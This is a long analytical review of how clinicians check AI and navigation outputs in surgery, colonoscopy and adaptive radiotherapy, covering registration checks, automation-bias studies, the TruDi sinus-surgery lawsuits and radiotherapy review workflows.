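A failed landmark check is strong evidence of an error, but a passed one is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because an error too small to see at the landmark can be much larger at the target. If the alignment is wrong by a rotation of 2° around a point on the surface of the head, a landmark 10 mm from that point will be off by about 0.3 mm, which nobody could see. A target 100 mm from the point will be off by 3.5 mm.

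The shape of the landmark matters too. Touching a smooth surface such as the forehead will show the surgeon if the alignment is too high or too low, but not if it has slipped sideways, because the pointer will still appear on the screen to rest on the skin.

Markers on the skin can cause a more serious problem. Suppose the skin has slid 3 mm since the scan and carried all the markers with it. The two lists of points still have the same shape, so the software can match them perfectly and calculate an excellent score, even though everything inside the skull is 3 mm from where the screen shows it. The score measures only how well the points fit each other. Touching one of the markers won't reveal the error either, because the pointer will appear exactly on the marker.

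Whether touching more points solves this depends on where they are. *SurgNavAR* (2026) describes a navigation system for headsets that display the scan over the surgeon's view of the patient. The researchers printed a plastic head with ten small dents, registered it using three to ten of them in different arrangements, and measured the error each time. The arrangement with six points had a larger error than the one with ten, but also a larger error than the one with five.

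All of this suggests that surgeons should check accuracy on a landmark that is close to the target and was not used for registration, and repeat the check after anything moves. However, there is often no landmark to touch near the target until the surgeon has cut down to it.

### Judging the fit by eye

When the system registers from X-rays, the person checking can compare the real X-ray with the simulated one. Errors of the same size can be obvious or nearly invisible in this comparison.

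Suppose the X-ray source is 1,000 mm from the detector and the bone is 700 mm from the source. If the software places the bone 5 mm too far to one side, the shadow moves by about 7 mm, which is easy to see. If it places the bone 5 mm too close to the source, the shadow of a 50 mm wide piece of bone grows by only half a millimetre. A second X-ray from the side would reveal this error, but it would take more time and expose the patient to more radiation.

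For years, researchers worked much harder on producing alignments than on checking them. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-guided Interventions* (2021), a review, found only four studies that used machine learning to verify whether a registration had succeeded, and it calls the neglect of general-purpose checks "a regrettable omission". None of the four methods used the images or overlays that a person would look at, and one seemed to need the correct answer in advance.

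The Johns Hopkins group has since studied how people judge alignments. In 2023, Sue Min Cho, Robert Grupp and others published a study of how different visual displays affect those judgments. The choice of display mattered, but the group later concluded that people cannot reliably detect misalignments with displays alone.

In a 2024 eye-tracking study, *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Russell Taylor and Mathias Unberath proposed that people's gaze may predict how well they perform together with the machine. If so, software might one day warn a team that the person checking has not looked at the part of the image where an error would show. Such software is still some way off. In 2025, the group listed gaze tracking among its ideas for future work, to learn how people detect misalignments.

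### An AI that checks the alignment

The 2025 study tried a different aid, an AI that gives a second opinion to the person checking the alignment. Cho and colleagues used CT scans and X-rays of five cadaver pelvises and added simulated X-rays to reach 200 images per pelvis. They ran a registration program on each image 100 times, each time from a different starting guess, producing about 100,000 alignments. Because they knew the true position of each pelvis, they could calculate how far off every alignment was. They counted an alignment as good if its mean target registration error was below 2 mm.

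The researchers trained a neural network to accept or reject the alignment based on both the real and simulated X-rays. They always tested it on a pelvis that was not in the training data.

Five engineers then judged 12 alignments in each of three conditions, with no help, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus an explanation. The researchers chose engineers because staff from industry might do this kind of checking in future. The explanation included whether the AI was certain and a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced it.

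The researchers showed participants as many wrong AI verdicts as right ones so that there would be enough errors to study. A plain average of the answers would have exaggerated how often the AI is wrong, so they weighted the results by how often each kind of verdict occurred in the full set of test alignments.

| Who decided | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the AI's verdict | about 71% |
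| People with the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| The AI alone | 76% |

People alone did only slightly better than chance. The AI helped them a lot, but they would have scored higher, at 76%, by copying it every time. Participants sometimes disagreed with the AI, but often when it was right. They still did well when its verdict was right, but frequently failed to override it when it was wrong.

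The explanations helped participants slightly with some of the AI's errors, but the overall score was lower than with the verdict alone. Participants still rated the AI as more helpful and trustworthy when it came with explanations. This is worrying because people who trust an AI more without judging it any better are more exposed to automation bias.

The study was very small, and the difference between 71% and 68.1% could easily be chance. If each participant's 12 tasks were split equally between the four kinds of verdict, each kind accounts for only 15 answers per condition. Correct rejections by the AI carry more than half of the weight, so changing one answer about them would move the score by about 3.6 points, which is more than the whole difference. The much larger gap between people alone and people with the AI is harder to dismiss, but it might not be the same for surgeons, who know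 the anatomy better than engineers do.

### Rejecting every alignment would score 72%

Even the AI's 76% is less impressive than it looks. Cho and colleagues published the share of each kind of verdict in the full test set, and those shares are enough to work out how a much simpler method would have done. They do not make this comparison themselves. It assumes that "positive" in their paper means an accepted alignment, which fits their remark that there were far more rejected alignments than accepted ones. Per 1,000 alignments, the shares come to:

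| | Error below 2 mm | Error of 2 mm or more |
|---|---|---|
| **AI accepts** | 226 | 188 |
| **AI rejects** | 51 | 534 |

In total, 722 of the alignments were bad (534 + 188), so someone who rejected every alignment without looking would be right about 72% of the time. That is more accurate than the people were in any of the three conditions, and only four percentage points less accurate than the AI.

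The AI accepted 188 bad alignments, which made up 45% of all the alignments it accepted. A surgeon who drilled whenever this AI approved would be relying on a bad alignment almost half the time, at least with a mix of alignments like the one in the study. Rejecting every alignment would avoid false acceptances, but the surgeon could then never use the navigation system.

False acceptances matter more than accuracy here, because a false acceptance can lead to a second operation or permanent damage, while a false rejection only means taking another X-ray and repeating the search. The weighted scores don't show how many of the bad alignments people accepted in each condition, which would be more useful to know.

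How often the AI's verdicts are right also depends heavily on the share of alignments that are bad. The researchers started the registration program from a wide range of guesses, so most of the results were bad. In an operating theatre, most would hopefully be good. Suppose that only 50 out of 1,000 are bad, and that the AI makes errors at the same rates as in the study. It would wrongly accept about 13 of the 50 bad alignments and wrongly reject about 175 of the 950 good ones. Fewer than 2% of the alignments it accepted would be bad, but more than four in five of its rejections would be false alarms. A team that saw so many false alarms might well begin to ignore the AI's rejections.

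In both settings, the AI misses about a quarter of the bad alignments. It could still be valuable as a second opinion if the person checking caught errors the AI missed. The study gives little reason to expect this, because participants seldom overrode the AI when it was wrong.

### What the AI's certainty means

The certainty shown in the explanations came from conformal prediction, in which the AI gives every answer it cannot rule out rather than always giving one. The AI counts as certain if only "accept" or only "reject" remains, and as uncertain if both do. An uncertain result works much like an abstention and signals that the person checking should look especially carefully.

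To decide when to rule out an answer, the researchers take alignments whose right answers they know and calculate how badly the AI's output fits each answer. For example, if the AI gives the right answer a probability of 80%, the misfit could be 0.2. They then find the level that 90% of the misfits do not exceed. Suppose this level is 0.7. If the AI gives "reject" a probability of 80% and "accept" 20% for a new alignment, the misfits are 0.2 and 0.8, so it rules out "accept" and keeps "reject". If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, both misfits are below 0.7 and both answers remain.

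If new cases resemble the ones used to set the level, the method mathematically guarantees that the right answer will be among the remaining ones at least 90% of the time, even if the AI's own probabilities are badly off. But this guarantee is easy to overinterpret.

The 90% figure applies to all alignments together, so the AI can be right less often than that when it is certain. Suppose it leaves both answers open for 60 out of 100 alignments. One of the two must be right, so any misses come from the other 40. If there are 10 misses, the AI is wrong in a quarter of the cases where it seemed certain.

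The guarantee is also an average over good and bad alignments. If only 5 in 100 alignments are bad, the AI could confidently accept all five and still meet the 90% target. A hospital would want a separate guarantee for bad alignments, since those injure patients.

Finally, the guarantee may fail for patients who differ from the cases used to set the level, such as someone with an old metal implant that changes the X-ray. The whole dataset has only five pelvises, so many patients will differ in some way.

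The AI's stated uncertainty may track its real error, but a hospital can't assume that it does. Cho and colleagues do not report how often the AI was wrong when it gave a single answer, which a surgeon would need to know. A hospital could measure this by collecting alignments whose errors are known and counting how many of the bad ones the AI accepted with apparent certainty.

### The TruDi sinus surgery case

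The Johns Hopkins studies took place outside the operating theatre, so nobody could get hurt. But patients say that wrong positions shown by TruDi, a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery, contributed to severe injuries. Surgeons use TruDi to confirm where their instruments are because the sinuses lie close to the base of the skull and to the carotid arteries, which supply the brain.

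In 2021, TruDi's maker at the time, the Johnson & Johnson unit Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of what happened next, which Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where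 the instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull by mistake. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon in Fort Worth, Marc Dean, inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean, that a carotid artery was injured, and that this led to a blood clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation in May 2023, also with Dean and TruDi. She alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during surgery, and she had a stroke that day.

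Fernihough's lawsuit also accuses Acclarent of adding AI as a marketing tool. It alleges that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave such a warning or independently verify the allegations in either suit. Dean had been a paid consultant for Acclarent since 2014. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the ongoing litigation.

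Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the navigation system or its AI. It argues that the FDA reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that nobody can use them alone to assign blame. The number of reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, but these counts don't account for how often surgeons used TruDi. If surgeons used it ten times as often after 2021, the reports could have increased this much without any change in safety. News of the first injuries might also have prompted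 more people to report problems. The reports don't establish the cause, but they are a good reason to investigate, since neither of these possibilities shows that the AI was harmless.

Even if TruDi did show an instrument in the wrong place, the AI may not have been responsible. The displayed position depends on the registration and the tracking of the instrument, and either can fail in a system without AI. The Arabic article *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ*, published in Asharq Al-Awsat, similarly argues that an investigator would have to separate the AI functions from the instrument tracking and from the way the team set up and used the system.

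Court records show how hard this is for a patient. According to Bishop's *AI Litigation Update*, Ralph began in August 2023 by asking a Texas court for permission to gather evidence before she sued. A judge ordered Acclarent to send a representative to testify, and the company appealed. In *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Justice Walker (2024) lists the three possible explanations Ralph wanted to investigate: that the surgeon was negligent, that the doctor who monitored her nerves during surgery was negligent, or that the navigation system was defective because of its AI.

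Ralph's lawyer told the court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. Dean's records indicated that he did not know he was near the carotid artery, and the monitoring company's representative had testified that everything seemed to be working properly. The lawyer also mentioned a voluntary recall with little explanation. In June 2024, the appeals court blocked the pre-suit testimony because Ralph had not shown that its benefit would outweigh the burden on Acclarent. The court did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

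Ralph later sued in Dallas County, and both lawsuits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that on 21 September 2026 the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas refused a request from Acclarent in a dispute over access to redacted parts of documents. The dispute was probably part of Ralph's case, because that court hears appeals from Dallas County. The court made no finding about what caused the injuries.

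If the lawyer's account of Dean's records is right, nothing in the room alerted him to the artery before the injury. The published accounts do not report whether he had checked TruDi against a landmark, or how close any such landmark was to the artery. An investigator would need that information, the software version and a recording of the screen to find the cause. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record the software version, the information it displayed and how the team responded, so that investigators can still trace an error after the manufacturer updates the software.

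## Do clinicians notice when live AI guidance is wrong?

A recording of the screen can help investigators after an injury, but the surgeon has to notice a wrong display while there is still time to stop. AI markings on live video ought to be easier to check than a navigation screen, because the surgeon can see the tissue they mark. But in the most direct experiment so far, surgeons accepted about three in five wrong suggestions. That result and another study's finding that an overlay made surgeons' choices much safer can both be true.

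### How the markings get onto the screen

Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, describe an overlay they built for one step of stomach cancer surgery. In this step, the surgeon cuts the membrane along the pancreas and then follows nearby arteries to remove the lymph nodes around them. The researchers collected videos of 67 operations at two Japanese hospitals and used 54 for training. A surgeon traced the pancreas, two arteries and a vein on still images, and an expert surgeon confirmed the tracings. A neural network then learned to produce similar outlines from the image alone. Software can outline and colour in these structures on each new frame of video.

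The network works from the same picture as the surgeon, so its outline is a prediction of what an expert would have drawn there, not an independent measurement like the X-ray that a team takes to align a scan. The surgeon can compare the outline with the colour and texture of the tissue, watch for the pulse of an artery, or pull a fold aside and look again. A suggested incision line is harder to check because no such line exists in the tissue, so the surgeon can only compare it with the line they would have chosen.

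Researchers usually score an outline by dividing the area where it overlaps the expert's tracing by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. The pancreas scored 0.66 and the three vessels between 0.22 and 0.28. Small errors lower the score more for thin structures. If the AI draws an artery at the right width but shifts it sideways by slightly more than half that width, the score drops to 0.28. A surgeon could still use that outline to find the artery, though not to cut along its edge. The researchers left out frames with smoke, blood or blur, so the scores don't cover the moments when a surgeon might most want help.

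Few surgeons have used such tools. The pituitary operation at University College London Hospitals in May 2026 was the first of its kind. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons and found that 79.2% had never used AI during surgery. Even so, 75.5% said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated tool, which means many were ready to rely on a kind of tool they had never seen fail. The survey began at a course on minimally invasive surgery, so it may have attracted people who like new technology.

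### Three in five wrong suggestions accepted

Morais, Filicori and colleagues tested what surgeons do when an overlay suggests the wrong incision. *The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026), a newsletter summary of their *Surgical Endoscopy* paper, describes a two-phase experiment in which 19 surgeons judged suggested incisions on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. The overlays were mock-ups, so the researchers could deliberately include wrong ones.

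The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were correct. These percentages imply about 160 right suggestions, so a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been correct about 69% of the time.

The surgeons accepted good suggestions only 16 percentage points more often than bad ones, a measure of how well they told the two apart. Because the experiment included only 71 wrong suggestions, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly three-quarters. Even accepting half of wrong suggestions would be alarming for a safety check.

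Suppose surgeons with these rates receive 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong.

| | Right suggestions (90) | Wrong suggestions (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon accepts** | 69 | 6 |
| **Surgeon rejects** | 21 | 4 |

Before the surgeons check them, 10% of the suggestions are wrong. Of the 75 they accept, 6 are wrong, or 8%, so checking lowers the error rate by only two percentage points. The surgeons also reject 25 suggestions, 21 of which were right. Those 21 rejections don't necessarily harm anyone, since the surgeon may choose an equally good line, but they waste much of the AI's help.

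It is less clear how many of the accepted errors the overlay caused. Some may reflect automation bias, but a surgeon might also accept a wrong line because they would have drawn the same one. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of another gallbladder system, found that trainee surgeons with five to six years of experience since qualifying correctly identified the surface of the gallbladder only 62% of the time without AI help.

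Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a stricter count that excludes such cases. In this online experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The study counted automation bias only when wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, and found a rate of 7%. The tasks are too different to compare the 7% directly with the 60.6%, but the stricter count is better for a hospital that wants to know what harm an AI adds. For the patient, however, a cut in the wrong place is just as harmful if the surgeon would have made the same mistake alone.

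### Rarer errors and a moving picture

About 31% of the suggestions in the Morais experiment were wrong. Hospitals would hopefully never use an AI that inaccurate, and people probably check differently when errors are rare. A surgeon who has seen 200 good overlays in a row has little reason to inspect the next one closely, so false acceptance could be even more common in practice than in the experiment.

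False rejection would probably become less common. Suppose only one suggestion in 100 is wrong. At the experiment's rates, surgeons would reject about 23 correct suggestions and have a 39% chance of catching the wrong one. They probably wouldn't work like that for long before they either stopped questioning the overlay or switched it off.

A moving image gives the surgeon more evidence of whether the AI is wrong than a still frame does, because an outline that flickers or slides across the tissue is visibly unreliable. But the surgeon has to judge the outline while operating. In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe, because participants' estimates moved further towards the AI's.

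Real errors may also be harder to catch than invented ones. An AI is likely to fail when blood covers the field or inflammation has distorted the anatomy, and surgeons are also least sure in those cases. On the other hand, the surgeons in the experiment had no patient in front of them, and people may take more care when a mistake can hurt someone. The rate in real operations could therefore be higher or lower than 60.6%, but there is no good evidence that it is much lower.

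### An overlay that made incisions safer

Ishibayashi and colleagues asked 20 surgeons to choose where to cut during a gastrectomy. Most were fairly inexperienced with the operation. They had assisted in about 100 but had led a median of only three. Each surgeon watched a 10- to 15-second clip that ended just before the incision and drew what they considered the best incision line on a still image. They then watched the same clip with the AI's outlines and drew a line again. Each surgeon did this for four operations. Three expert surgeons, who did not know which lines were drawn with the AI's help, scored each line from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal).

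AI assistance cut the odds of an unsafe line, meaning one scored 1 or 2, to a quarter (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41). For example, if 30 out of 100 lines were unsafe without AI, about 10 would be unsafe with it. The average score rose by 0.64 points.

Part of this improvement may come from a second look at the clip rather than from AI, because every surgeon drew the line unaided before seeing the overlay. A control group that watched the plain clip twice would have shown the size of this effect. A separate test on six other videos mostly avoided the problem by giving half of the surgeons AI help for the first three videos and the other half for the last three. Surgeons found an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner on average with AI. They found it correctly every time both with and without AI, so this test showed a gain only in speed.

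### Why both results can be true

The gastrectomy study measured surgeons' average performance with the AI as it was, while the Morais experiment separately examined what happened when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An AI can help on average and still mislead people whenever it makes a mistake.

Suppose surgeons working alone choose a safe line in 70 of 100 operations. Suppose also that, with an AI that is right in 90 of the 100, they choose safely about 95% of the time when it is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. The 40% is roughly the share of wrong suggestions that surgeons rejected in the Morais experiment.

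| | Safe lines without AI | Safe lines with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (90 operations) | 63 | 86 |
| AI is wrong (10 operations) | 7 | 4 |
| **All 100 operations** | **70** | **90** |

Unsafe lines fall from 30 to 10, an odds ratio of about 0.26, so surgeons who miss most of the AI's errors could still produce almost exactly the benefit the gastrectomy study found. However, three patients who would have had a safe incision without the AI get an unsafe one. With these numbers, the AI would have to be wrong about 45% of the time before it caused as many unsafe lines as it prevented.

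That calculation treats all unsafe lines as equally bad, but they may not be. If the AI's errors tend to occur beside a major artery, a few of them could outweigh a larger number of small improvements elsewhere.

Another difference is that the gastrectomy system coloured the anatomy and left the surgeon to work out where to cut, whereas the mock overlays proposed the cut itself. A surgeon can treat a rough outline of the pancreas as a hint and keep well clear of the organ, but can only follow or reject a proposed line. Surgeons probably think harder when they are shown only the anatomy, though neither study compared the two kinds of display. Surgeons in Badaloni and colleagues' survey rated anatomy recognition as more useful than decision-making guidance (4.57 versus 3.51 out of 5).

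### Does experience protect the surgeon?

Experience seems to help, but not enough to rely on. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists lost a lot of accuracy, but less than their junior colleagues. Aubreville found that pathologists with more experience or more belief in their own ability depended less on the AI. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence is not a sign that someone has checked properly.

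Overlays may also make experienced surgeons less likely to recognise an injury. In the randomised study *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real injuries, either plain or with the overlay from Eureka, the system in use at St Mark's. For one video, recognition of the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with Eureka, but the confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Among surgeons with an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery, 70.4% recognised that injury with Eureka and 84.6% without.

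That difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. The paper suggests, as speculation, that colours on the screen may distract experts or disrupt how they usually search an image. This is worth testing properly, because the overlay could make it harder for senior surgeons to spot problems in the image when a hospital relies on them to catch the AI's errors.

### Judging the safety view in gallbladder surgery

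Gallbladder removal has a natural hold point. Before cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery, the surgeon is supposed to reach the "critical view of safety". This means clearing the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle beside the gallbladder, separating the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirming that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. These should be the duct and the artery. The danger is that the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct, which drains the liver, for one of them.

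*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, which found that a visual illusion was the main cause of 97% of them. The surgeons had mostly mistaken the wrong duct for the right one and carefully cut it. A surgeon who makes this mistake feels no doubt and has no particular reason to check again, so a second opinion from an AI could be very valuable.

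The value of an AI check depends on whether the AI makes different mistakes from the surgeon. Developers train these systems on surgeons' own judgements of whether the critical view of safety is complete, and surgeons often disagree about that, particularly about whether the hepatocystic triangle is clear. If the AI wrongly approves the view, it confirms the surgeon's misreading of the anatomy just before the surgeon cuts. A wrong rejection can also cause harm, because it prompts the surgeon to keep dissecting. In a badly inflamed gallbladder, completing the view can be dangerous or impossible, and a surgeon who obeys the AI could cause the bile duct injury that the view is meant to prevent.

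Language models that narrate the operation are not ready to make this judgement either. STITCHES reports on another study, published in October 2026, in which better prompts made the AI's narration sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable. Whoever has to verify the output could easily mistake fluent surgical language for competence.

Researchers have begun to test this kind of guidance in live operations. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists a randomised trial that plans to enrol 70 participants and is due to end in July 2026. One AI model colours safe areas green and dangerous areas red on a monitor in theatre, and another gives written feedback on the three requirements. The green areas resemble the "green-light language" that the gallbladder review warns against.

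A trial of that size can show whether surgeons change what they do, but not whether fewer patients are injured. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of these operations. If the usual rate were 0.3%, researchers would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had halved it. The review covered 39 reports up to August 2026 on AI systems for gallbladder anatomy and safety. Six had reached feasibility tests in the operating room, and none showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

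### False alarms in colonoscopy

Researchers have studied live AI longest in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The software draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp while the doctor withdraws the camera. The main aim is to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

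*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Results from routine practice are more mixed. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI helped doctors of every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. But *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already had high detection rates, found no significant improvement. Most of the extra adenomas in that trial were tiny, and advanced adenomas were no more common with AI.

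A false alarm in colonoscopy is fairly easy to deal with. If a box appears around a fold or a bubble, the doctor can rinse the area or move closer to check. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that false alarms add about 9 to 34 seconds per examination. This short delay doesn't show how well doctors judge the alarms, because a doctor who had learned to ignore the boxes would also be quick.

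The same review found that doctors using AI remove about 11% to 39% more harmless growths. These removals are not quite false acceptances in the way that following a wrong incision line is, because the box usually surrounds a real growth and the doctor often cannot be certain what it is until a pathologist has examined it. Removing it is a reasonable way to avoid leaving an adenoma behind. But each removal carries a small risk and adds laboratory work, and a doctor who feels obliged to act on every box does little to filter the AI's output.

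Missed growths are harder for doctors to notice than false alarms, because no box appears when the AI overlooks an adenoma. Doctors will find it only if they search the bowel as carefully as they would without the AI, so it is important to know whether they keep that ability.

### Do doctors lose the skill they need for checking?

A 2025 study at four Polish centres suggested that they may lose it quickly. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, then did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. According to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

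The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when they worked without it afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be quite small.

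The bigger problem is that other things changed at the same time. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after AI arrived, so they may have paid less attention to each one. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, because they were not randomly assigned. The researchers acknowledged that their observational study cannot rule out such explanations.

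Later evidence has not confirmed the loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a 2026 Norwegian trial, tested for it. According to Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), the trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in their unaided performance. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single-centre study with AI in half of the examination rooms, doctors' detection without AI improved over three years.

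The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not directly contradict the Polish one. The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, while the Polish team counted adenomas of any size. Doctors who had got worse only at spotting the smallest growths could do badly on the Polish measure and normally on the Norwegian one. Such a loss might also be less serious for patients, since the smallest growths are the least dangerous. A large, general loss of skill after a few months of using AI looks unlikely, but a smaller loss in some departments is quite possible.

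If the Polish effect is real, some earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit. Healthcare in Europe quotes the researchers as suggesting that doctors in the comparison groups may have performed worse than usual because they were using AI the rest of the time.

Some lost skills don't matter. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, and no one minds. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, thinks AI is different from a stethoscope because it needs long-term human supervision. Someone has to notice if its performance declines, and in colonoscopy that takes a doctor who can still find the polyps the software misses. A department can monitor whether its doctors keep this skill by continuing to do some colonoscopies without AI and tracking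 how many adenomas they find.

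## How are AI-made radiotherapy plans checked while the patient waits?

A second look at an AI-made plan in online adaptive radiotherapy can take several minutes, and the patient's organs keep moving in the meantime. Checks are faster in colonoscopy, where a doctor who doubts the AI can rinse the bowel and look again within seconds.

Radiotherapy destroys cancer cells with radiation, usually in daily sessions over several weeks. Traditionally, staff make one plan from a CT scan and use it for the whole course, even though the bladder is fuller on some days than on others. To avoid missing the tumour, they treat a margin of tissue around it. In online adaptive radiotherapy, they scan the patient on the treatment table at each session and make a new plan for that day's anatomy, so the margin can be smaller. AI makes the planning fast enough to do while the patient lies there. *Adaptive Radiotherapy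 in the Era of Image Guidance and Artificial Intelligence* (Srinivasan and Njeh, 2026) concludes that adapting the plan can correct the dose and reduce side effects in some settings, but that there is little proof so far that patients live longer.

### From scan to beam in half an hour

Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues (2026) timed each step of 744 sessions at an Amsterdam hospital that used Ethos, a treatment system made by Varian (*Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer*).

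| Step | What happens | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First scan | Staff position the patient and take a scan | 5.0 |
| Outlining | AI outlines the organs, and software adapts the outline of the target | 1.4 |
| Outline review | Staff correct the organs, then the target | 10.0 |
| Planning | Software makes a new plan and recalculates the original one for today's anatomy | 2.6 |
| Plan review | Staff choose between the two plans and check an independent dose calculation | 3.7 |
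| Second scan | Staff check that the target is still inside the margin | 1.8 |
| Treatment | The machine delivers the radiation | 2.7 |
| Third scan | Staff check whether the target moved during treatment | 3.4 |

The whole session took a median of 33 minutes, and reviewing the outlines took almost four times as long as delivering the radiation. *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 24 minutes over 613 prostate cancer sessions in Berlin. Published times range from 15 to 70 minutes, compared with 10 to 15 for conventional sessions, according to *Online adaptive radiotherapy* (Shepherd, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

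The target is harder to review than the organs. Staff can see the edge of the bladder on the scan, but the target often has no visible edge because it includes nearby tissue that may contain too few cancer cells to see. The software therefore takes the target a doctor drew on an earlier scan and stretches it to fit the organs' new positions. A reviewer has to compare the two scans and judge whether the stretched outline still covers the same tissue.

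Staff rarely keep the original plan. They chose the new one in 95% of the Berlin sessions and in all but one of the Amsterdam sessions.

### What the minutes replace

A conventional plan takes days, and several people see it before treatment starts. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* describes a department where doctors, physicists and planners met daily to review new outlines and prescriptions, and 28% of cases needed changes before planning could begin. Physicists can also deliver a finished plan to a test object and measure the dose the object receives.

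Staff cannot hold that meeting during an adaptive session or use a test object while the patient is on the table, as Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*. Instead, a second computer program recalculates the dose. In Berlin, every adapted plan passed this test. That is reassuring about the dose calculation but not about the outlines, which neither program checks. If an outline leaves out part of the tumour, both programs can calculate the same dose for a plan that misses that part.

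Staff cannot inspect everything the software does. Balaji and colleagues cite a finding that on Ethos systems without a newer type of scanner, users cannot see how the software aligns the original scan with the new one to calculate the dose. Staff could therefore miss an error in that alignment.

Some checks can still be done early. Lin and Kavanaugh, in *Physicists should perform reference planning for CBCT guided online adaptive radiotherapy*, explain that each day's plan reuses the margins and other settings of a reference plan made before the first session. It is important for a physicist to review these settings while no patient is waiting, because a wrong margin in the reference plan will be repeated at every session. During the live review, staff can then focus on what nobody could know beforehand, mainly where the organs and the target are that day.

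### How often staff change the outlines

In *Minimizing human interference in an online fully automated daily adaptive radiotherapy workflow*, Azzarouali, Goudschaal and colleagues (2024) studied 340 sessions for bladder cancer. Staff corrected the AI's outline of the bladder in 91% of sessions, the tumour area in 68% and the rectum in 13%. They left everything unchanged in 4%.

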